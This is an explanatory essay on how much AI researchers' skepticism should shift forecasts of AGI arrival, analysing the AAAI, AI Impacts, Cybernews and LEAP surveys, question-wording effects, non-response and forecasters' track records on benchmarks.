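# How much AI researchers' skepticism should change forecasts of AI capabilities and arrival dates

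## What do researchers doubt when they doubt that advanced AI is near?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when computer systems will be able to do particular kinds of work, and how likely that is by a given year. Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Leaders of AI companies often give early dates for it. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has said that it "could come as early as 2026", and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Fortune (2025) reported both remarks and said that many researchers in the field saw such claims as marketing.

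Researchers who know the technology well often say they doubt that an AI capability will arrive soon, or that current methods can reach it. It seems natural to move one's own forecast towards theirs. Their doubts differ, so how far to move depends first on what exactly each researcher doubts.

### What a forecast contains

A forecast of when AGI will arrive assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Someone might give it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 25% by 2032, 50% by 2042 and 80% by 2070, with the remaining 20% covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2042. A second forecaster could share that median but give AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a tenth of the first forecaster's figure. So when researchers give a median in the 2040s, such as the 2042 that Portfolio's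 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports from a survey in late 2024, they are not necessarily ruling out 2029.

Forecasters rely on two kinds of measurement, benchmarks and time horizons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar interactive environments and infer the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, so the same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours finishes about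 half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. To forecast AGI from either measure, someone must extrapolate it and decide what level would amount to AGI.

Researchers know the subject, but superforecasters also deserve a hearing because of their forecasting record. Tournament organisers have picked out superforecasters for proven accuracy, usually on political and economic questions that resolve fairly soon.

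AGI is the least clearly defined term in this debate. After Astra was released in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Two people may therefore hold the same view of what Astra can do, even if one denies that AGI is near and the other thinks it is already here.

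### Doubts about the date, about one ability and about economic effect

Mint's *Future of AI* sorts well-known experts into two camps. It places the researchers Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng in the skeptical camp, which it says believes that AI has a long way to go before it approaches human-like intelligence and that people overstate the threat to jobs. A person could easily accept one of these claims and reject the other. Skepticism can mean at least four different doubts: about when advanced AI will arrive, whether AI will gain a particular ability, how much it will affect the economy, and whether present techniques can produce advanced AI at all.

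Doubt about the date bears most directly on a forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and a well-informed researcher thinks that far too high, the forecaster has reason to lower it. But knowing that the researcher doubts 2030 isn't enough to tell whether the probability should move to 2033 or 2080. A researcher whose median is 2042 disagrees sharply with Amodei's 2026 and may still allow a real chance of AGI within a few years. The charge of marketing is weaker evidence still. If it is correct, it gives a forecaster a reason to ignore what Altman and Amodei say and undo any change made because of it, but it is not in itself evidence for a late date.

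Other doubts concern one missing ability. For example, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) has a chapter on factuality, which it defines as refraining from false statements. The chapter describes most scientists as pessimistic about a solution in the near future. If AGI requires factuality, it cannot arrive before factuality is solved. More generally, the probability of AGI by some year can be no higher than the probability of the least likely ability it requires by that year. A forecaster who comes to put 30% on factual AI by 2032 must then put no more than 30% on AGI by 2032. One who already put 20% on AGI might lower that figure slightly or leave it unchanged.

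AGI may not need to avoid all false statements, since no person does. If the standard is a competent professional, the system only has to be wrong about as rarely as the professional is, so AGI could exist even if the pessimists about factuality are right.

Doubt about AI's economic effects is the least relevant to when advanced AI will arrive. Expecting offices to adopt AI slowly, or most jobs to survive it, is a prediction about employment and growth that implies almost nothing about what the systems will be able to do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses, that asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 11% named malicious use, 7% named jobs and only 3% named existential risk. The study concludes that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology", whose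 harms come from the way people deploy it, rather than as potential superintelligence. That may well describe the field's mood accurately, but a researcher's chief worry is poor evidence of when they expect advanced AI, since someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still worry most about fraud.

Economic doubts can affect forecasts of capability in two ways. First, some definitions of advanced AI include economic conditions. The survey behind the 2042 figure concerned machines that do every task better *and more cheaply* than people. When researchers considered the automation of every occupation instead, their median moved to 2098. Second, doubts about AI's earnings can affect investment. Early dates help to justify investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune, and if AI earned much less than investors hope, the spending that drives progress could shrink.

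### Doubt about the method: the AAAI survey

The most cited evidence of researchers' skepticism shows the remaining kind of doubt, which is about method, and comes from the same AAAI report. Francesca Rossi, then the society's president, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on the report from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The society also surveyed its wider community to accompany the report, and 475 people responded. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and just over half were in North America.

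Respondents judged the statement that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely", in the wording that O'Donovan and colleagues quote. The statement gave no date. "Scaling up" means using larger models, more data and more computation, without changing the design. "Current" refers to the approaches in use when the respondents answered, no later than early 2025, so a 2027 system that worked differently would not prove them wrong. Respondents may also have meant different probabilities by "unlikely", some perhaps as high as 35%.

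Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* left out much of this. It narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, and changed "unlikely" to "dead end". It also reported the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers. The actual base may be smaller, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a share in that range answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

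O'Donovan and colleagues think this style of survey is better than one that asks researchers for predictions, because predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in a science. They may be right that it gives a better picture of the field, but forecasters will find it hard to use a judgement without a date or a number.

It also matters what the doubters think is missing. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. Symbolic techniques are programs that apply exact rules to explicit statements, and engineers already use them widely, for instance to verify chip designs. The AAAI report describes combining them with learned models as an active area of research. For a researcher who holds this view, the missing piece might be a way to combine two existing technologies,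 which could happen next year or take thirty years. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Rossi, whose own doubts concern both method and ability. She said that AI still struggles with basic reasoning and would have to truly understand to get near AGI.

How much doubt about present methods should lower a forecast depends on how quickly the forecaster expects breakthroughs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 60% chance that present methods are enough for AGI, and a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 if they are. If they are not, AGI needs a breakthrough, and the forecaster expects breakthroughs to come fast enough to give a 50% chance by 2035. The total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 62%. The forecaster then learns of the AAAI survey, accepts its doubt in full, and cuts the chance that present methods are enough to 20%. The total falls by 8 points, to 54%. For another forecaster, who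 expects breakthroughs to come slowly and gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 if one is needed, the same cut lowers the total by 24 points, from 46% to 22%.

### Doubters with early dates: the Cybernews survey

A more recent survey found researchers who combine the two views. Cybernews, a news site, surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the shares, from which the head counts in the table are calculated.

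| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| AGI within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| AGI in three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% | 4 |
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | 54 |
| Current methods may be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |

Of the 103 researchers, 54 think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 48 think that it exists or will within two years. These could be entirely different people, since the two groups total 102. But 68 think that AGI exists or will within five years, so at least 19 of them must also think that it needs a breakthrough. Even if all 23 who think AGI already exists also think that it needed no breakthrough, 54 of the other 80 think that it needs one and 45 expect AGI within five years, so at least 19 must hold both views. Those views are consistent if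 these researchers expect the breakthrough, and AGI after it, by about 2031.

Some researchers may expect a fundamental discovery on that schedule because they think AI may help to make it. In the same survey, 26.2% said that AI can already speed up its own research and development with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. This explanation is a guess, because the published shares do not show whether these are the same people who expect the discovery.

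The arithmetic above holds for the 103 people who answered the survey, but the survey is much weaker evidence about the profession as a whole. Even with a random sample of this size, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, and this sample was not random. A news site's online questionnaire probably attracts people who already have strong opinions on its subject. Respondents could qualify by contributing to a preprint, which need not be peer reviewed. Some 44% of them were in Europe and only 21% in North America, where the leading American laboratories are. The 22.3% who think that AGI exists also answered within weeks of Huang's and Brockman's announcements, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* presents that figure as a sign of persistent disagreement over the definition. The difference between AAAI's 76% and Cybernews' 52.4% does not show that doubt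 about method has declined, because the two surveys asked different groups different questions. A researcher may think that scaling alone will fail but that ordinary engineering, with no fundamental breakthrough, will supply what is missing.

### The question in exact form

To work out how much a doubt should change a forecast, a forecaster first has to define three things. A is the event that AGI, on a stated definition, exists by a stated year. D is the discovery that certain researchers hold a certain doubt. K is everything else the forecaster knows, including benchmark results, the money going into the field and any arguments the researchers have published. The forecaster's probability of A is P(A | K) before the discovery and P(A | K, D) after it, and the weight of the doubt is the difference between them.

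How much a researcher's doubt should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knows. If a forecaster has studied the factual errors of current systems and lowered the forecast because of them, learning that a researcher is doubtful because of the same errors should change little. Learning that the researcher has spent two years on an unpublished, failed attempt to remove those errors should change more. According to the AAAI report, the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and its members learned to avoid speculating about the future. Researchers who are cautious out of habit would express much the same doubt whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so their doubt tells a forecaster less.

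## What do surveys of researchers say, and how much depends on the wording?

The AAAI survey recorded researchers' doubts but no arrival dates. For those, forecasters usually turn to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2042 and 2098 medians both come from the latest round, whose results came out in September 2026. They are 56 years apart, even though the two questions look almost alike and were answered by researchers from the same sample.

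### Four rounds of one survey

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

The 2042 median is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2098 median is for full automation of labor (FAOL), which applies the same test to every occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks respondents to judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. A forecaster who thinks a war or a financial crash might interrupt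 AI research therefore needs a somewhat later date than the survey's, even if they otherwise agree with the respondents.

The median forecast for HLMI was 2061 in 2016 and hardly moved for six years. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave a preliminary figure of 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and later publications give 2060. The median then fell to 2047 in October 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a 13-year shift from one survey to the next. By December 2024 it was 2042. The median forecast had therefore gone from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024.

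The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may have two causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time, which gave researchers good reason to change their minds. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from authors at two conferences to authors at all six venues, and the number of participants rose from 738 to 2,778, so some of the shift may come from the added participants. The wider invitations can't explain the median's five-year drop between 2023 and 2024, since the six venues stayed the same.

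### From three answers each to one date

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve often used for waiting times, to those points. Two numbers fix the curve's shape, so it rarely passes exactly through all three points, and the analysts choose the closest fit. For each future year, they then average the probabilities from everyone's curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes this method from the 2023 paper, which used it to combine the HLMI answers of 1,714 people.

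Here is a small example with three invented researchers who answer at the end of 2024. Ada gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 8 and 90% within 19. Ben's answers are 6, 20 and 46 years, and Chloe's are 25, 80 and 185. Gamma curves with medians of 8, 20 and 80 years pass close to all nine answers, and give these probabilities:

| | By 2034 | By 2044 | By 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 62% | 92% | 99% |
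| Ben | 21% | 50% | 72% |
| Chloe | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Average | 28% | 50% | 61% |

The headline figure is 2044 because the average reaches 50% in about that year. Averaging the three middle answers directly would have given 36 years, or 2060.

If Chloe became far more doubtful and multiplied all her answers by ten, the average of the middle answers would jump to about 2300, but the headline would move only from 2044 to 2046. She already gave HLMI a very low chance by 2044, and that chance can't go below zero. The headline therefore reflects the number of doubtful researchers much more than the strength of their doubt. If a tenth of the field went from thinking HLMI was a century away to thinking it was impossible in principle, the published median would barely change.

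### Asking for years or for probabilities

The three points come from one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents see 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years, as Ada, Ben and Chloe did. In the fixed-years version, they see three dates, such as ten years ahead, twenty years ahead and a later date, and supply the probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one version for the whole survey.

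People tend to give later forecasts when a survey asks for the probability of HLMI by fixed years than when it asks for the year by which HLMI reaches a fixed probability. A researcher with a settled probability curve would give the same forecast either way, but some may have no exact belief beforehand and form one from the numbers in the question. For example, someone who thinks of HLMI as "decades off" might give it a 3% chance within ten years because ten years sounds short. The same person might find ten years about right if asked how long it will take for HLMI to have a 10% chance of arriving.

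The fixed-probabilities version is also hard to answer for anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. A researcher who gives "never" a 20% chance has no correct year to give for when the probability reaches 90%, and probably writes down a very distant one. In the fixed-years version, that researcher can give lower probabilities. The headline figure combines answers to both versions.

The format in which people state a probability may also affect their answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) on the chance of human extinction. Some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than other respondents did. Grace replies that she knows of only one such finding, and that people who have thought hard about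 AI don't seem to move towards very low probabilities. A forecaster using a median date can ignore this problem, because the median depends on probabilities around 50%. It matters more for small probabilities, such as whether researchers give HLMI a 1% or 0.01% chance of arriving next year.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

The largest wording effect is the gap between HLMI and FAOL:

| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
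|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey puts FAOL half a century after HLMI, which is very strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too. FAOL therefore can't come after HLMI, and for any year its probability should be at least as high.

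Adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions are about what is feasible. Zvi found the gap the weirdest part of the 2023 survey, and wondered whether researchers really expect to have machines that do everything better and then "sit on that for several generations". No respondent has to believe this, because entirely different people answered the two questions, as one of Zvi's readers pointed out. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the two groups should hold the same opinions on average, and a difference this large must come almost entirely from the questions.

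Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so wide, but think that the different definitions and ways of asking explain part of it. One plausible reason is that "task", in the HLMI question, suggests something short and separate, like an item on a benchmark, while "occupation", in the FAOL question, brings to mind a surgeon or a head teacher, whose job involves judgement and responsibility. The FAOL question also comes after questions about particular occupations, including one that the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated, so the respondent already has a hard case in mind. If this explanation is right, the HLMI group overlooked hard cases that the FAOL group remembered, which would make the later FAOL date the more considered one. But the FAOL group may also have thought about whether patients and parents would accept machines, despite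 instructions to ignore this. The published dates fit both explanations.

News reports usually give the HLMI date alone. Grace acknowledged this problem in 2022, describing her own headline as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation. Tom Adamczewski tried to correct it in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024). He reanalysed the 2023 answers and merged the HLMI and FAOL responses into a single forecast of when machines will be able to do all human work. Its median is 2073, 26 years later than the 2047 in the headlines. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's answers, but this made little difference, far less than the choice of which question to count.

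The case for merging is that a forecaster has no good reason to use only the wording with the earlier date if both wordings describe nearly the same event and nobody knows which one better captures what researchers think. But neither group gave 2073 as its answer, and if one wording misled people, merging mixes its error into the better answers. The merged date is best treated as a hedge between the two wordings, and a forecaster who thinks people understood one question better should lean towards that one. Merging the December 2024 answers in the same way would give a date somewhere between 2042 and 2098.

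### The people who did not answer

When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader replied that she was skeptical of any survey with a 15% response rate. She suspected that many researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened this one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the survey, mainly over its questions about human extinction.

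Grace has answered these complaints in the AI Impacts FAQ. Large surveys of specialists often get low response rates. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it led her to expect around 10% for mailing lists of over 20,000 people, and O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% from theirs. Her team wrote to every author it could find, paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median estimate of the risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else.

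This defends the extinction figure well, but much of it doesn't apply to the dates. The check on people who had thought little about the subject concerns the risk median. The vague invitation also helps less, because in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", which hid the questions about extinction but not that the survey was about the future. A researcher who thinks forecasting AI is a waste of time could have deleted the email for that reason. If such people also tend to expect slow progress, the survey misses some of the firmest skeptics. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, but only 12 used it.

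When only 5% of people drop out of a survey, an analyst can assume they would all have answered at one extreme and show that the median hardly moves, as Grace does for the extinction questions. This check doesn't help when 90% never reply, because the same assumption would allow almost any median. The forecaster then has to judge whether the people who didn't reply resemble those who did.

The evidence about who is missing from the survey mostly suggests that the HLMI median is a little too late. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*,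 Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found the academics more skeptical that AI would bring explosive growth. The sample was small and the question somewhat different, but the result makes it likely that a survey with more company researchers would give earlier dates.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns, however, that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who expect little from AI are less likely to go into it, and a higher response rate wouldn't correct for their absence. A forecaster probably shouldn't shift the date much in either direction to account for non-response. Changing the question moved the median by 56 years within the same sample of respondents, far more than the known differences between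 respondents and non-respondents would suggest.

### A standing panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same panel every month, rather than thousands of researchers every year or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Because the experts are not all AI researchers, a LEAP median reflects the views of a mixed group of informed people.

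In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI using a demanding definition. A system counts only if it does better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system that beat almost all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only equalled the average architect would not count. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median dates are 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

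The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which itself has an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, so it would be a mistake to report that "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The 40% is approximate because medians from a group don't multiply exactly. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050.

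LEAP's forecast is also hard to compare with that of AI Impacts. HLMI covers physical work, including plumbing and surgery, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work and doesn't mention cost. That makes it easier to reach on these points, yet its date is later than 2042. The 90th-percentile standard and the presence of economists on the panel may explain some of this. The LEAP experts had also seen over a year more of AI progress when they answered, so one would expect their date to be earlier. Two careful surveys can therefore differ by a decade or so, and no one can tell how much of the difference comes from different expectations about AI.

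METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a system will complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The typical expert therefore expects AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about twenty years before AGI arrives. Their skepticism must be mostly about the step from such tasks to every kind of desk work at a very high standard. The superforecasters, who have the better forecasting record, are slightly less skeptical than the experts on both questions.

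None of these medians shows how much the experts disagree with each other. In the example above, the averaged curve gives HLMI a 28% chance by 2034, but Ada says 62% and Chloe 2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the researchers, and Chloe herself is hardly unsure at all. Three researchers who each said 28% would produce the same average without disagreeing. A forecaster should treat the two cases differently. Asking a fourth researcher won't help much if everyone is equally unsure. But if Ada and Chloe are both confident and contradict each other, at least one of them is badly wrong, and finding out why they disagree could be more useful than the average. The real surveys also contain a good deal of disagreement. AI Impacts reported it among individuals in 2023, and Grace accepts that answers so widely spread must be fairly inaccurate individually, though the group's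 combined judgement could still be good.

### How 23% of panelists became a 23% chance

A survey answer is easy to misreport as a different claim, as LEAP's organisers did in 2025. They had described several scenarios for the state of AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and asked each panelist what share of the panel would eventually say that reality most closely matched each scenario. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

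A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. The institute agreed and changed the report in November 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability the expert gives to at least half the panel choosing it. Suppose an expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. This expert answers 23% but gives no chance to a majority choosing "rapid". Another expert might think there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will. That expert's expected share is also 23%. An expected share of 23% is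 therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". The probability cannot be higher, because half of anything above 46% is more than 23%.

The panel still uses its own later judgement to settle questions, as with the 80% chance that "most panelists will agree" that AGI exists. This question is worded as a probability, so it avoids the 2025 mistake. But the forecast is about agreement among experts, which could come years after the system itself. Given how much people argued in September 2026 over whether AGI had already arrived, the delay might be long.

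### Using a survey median in a forecast

The surveys can settle some disputes about what researchers think. In 2023 the averaged HLMI curve reached 10% in 2027, so the field as a whole had not ruled out very early dates, though most researchers did not think HLMI was only a few years away. The surveys are also fairly good evidence of which way opinion is moving, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and any distortion from the wording should affect each round in roughly the same way. Both medians moved earlier in each of the last two rounds. However, the most recent answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the next 22 months.

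To forecast a date, a forecaster first needs to choose the survey question closest to the event they care about. The definition matters a lot, even when the same people answer. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but Playtech reports that only 5.9% said this of superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses the best human experts in a wide range of fields. If the event is AGI that does intellectual work at the level of a competent professional, HLMI is too strict, because it includes all physical work and every last task. That is a reason to expect AGI somewhat before the date a researcher gives for HLMI. It doesn't help a forecaster choose between the HLMI and FAOL answers, because FAOL is too strict in the same ways.

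The wording also matters for near-term forecasts, though the gap in years is smaller. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years, compared with 69 at the median. But 2037 is halfway between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI, so researchers asked about tasks must have given machines that can do all human work a chance of around 30% by that year, compared with 10% from those asked about occupations. Someone whose own forecast was 20% would have had to raise it to agree with the first group and lower it to agree with the second.

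## How accurate have researchers' forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, researchers and other forecasters have answered dozens of questions about short-term AI progress, such as what score the best AI system would reach on a benchmark by a certain year. Their answers are easier to check than a forecast of AGI in 2042, which nobody can score yet. On most of the benchmark questions, AI progressed faster than the typical forecaster expected. But some forecasters got the pace about right, others expected too much progress, and a large share of the surprises came from mathematics.

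### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes incentives for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

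Three of those questions were about benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. Participants also forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on the results AI systems reached:

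| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the MMLU result a 25% chance, so it doesn't show on its own that they were wrong. All four results showed faster progress than the forecasters expected, however, which suggests a bias. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.2% by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But a general improvement in language models would raise every score at once. If the four results were bound to occur together, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts' record on AI is therefore somewhere between a moderate surprise and a very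 bad miss, and the superforecasters' is worse on either assumption.

The experts' lead may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation is that specialists expect more of their technology than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly and less accurate when it doesn't. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

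Individual participants from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

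The institute compared how accurate participants in this tournament were about 2024 with the size of the risks they saw by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Luck accounts for a good deal of anyone's score on 38 questions, so a real link could have gone undetected. Still, the result gives a forecaster no reason to adopt the long-run views of whoever scored best.

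Some evidence suggests that researchers learn from their misses. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran contests to forecast AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, with the true scores falling far out in the upper tails of their forecasts. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched the results more closely, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

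### Scores that arrived years early

LEAP's experts have made similar errors more recently, with much more evidence available. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the best AI system's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

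This apparent five-year error is based on only 15 problems, a limitation that a reader of the institute's post pointed out. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The median expert expected about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about how fast AI was improving in general.

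FrontierMath is a better test because it has several hundred problems, many at graduate or research level. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares the forecasts he made as a LEAP panelist with what happened. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, and expected the best score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

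The panel's forecasts of time horizons went out of date within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute acknowledges that on 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is slightly below the experts' median, but it is more than 80% of the increase they expected, with more than seven months left. Todd's forecast was 6 hours.

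These examples may make the panel look worse than it is. A forecast for the end of 2026 is known to be too low as soon as AI exceeds it, but nobody can know it was too high until the deadline passes. Counting only the questions settled early will therefore turn up mostly underestimates, even if the panel is right on average. The tournament results avoid this problem for questions about a value in a fixed year, such as the price of hydrogen in 2024.

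### A famous unsolved problem

Researchers' own largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, according to Todd, the median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem was about 2054. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's experts expected faster progress, but their question was easier to satisfy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives 81% for the most optimistic quarter and 30% for the least optimistic.

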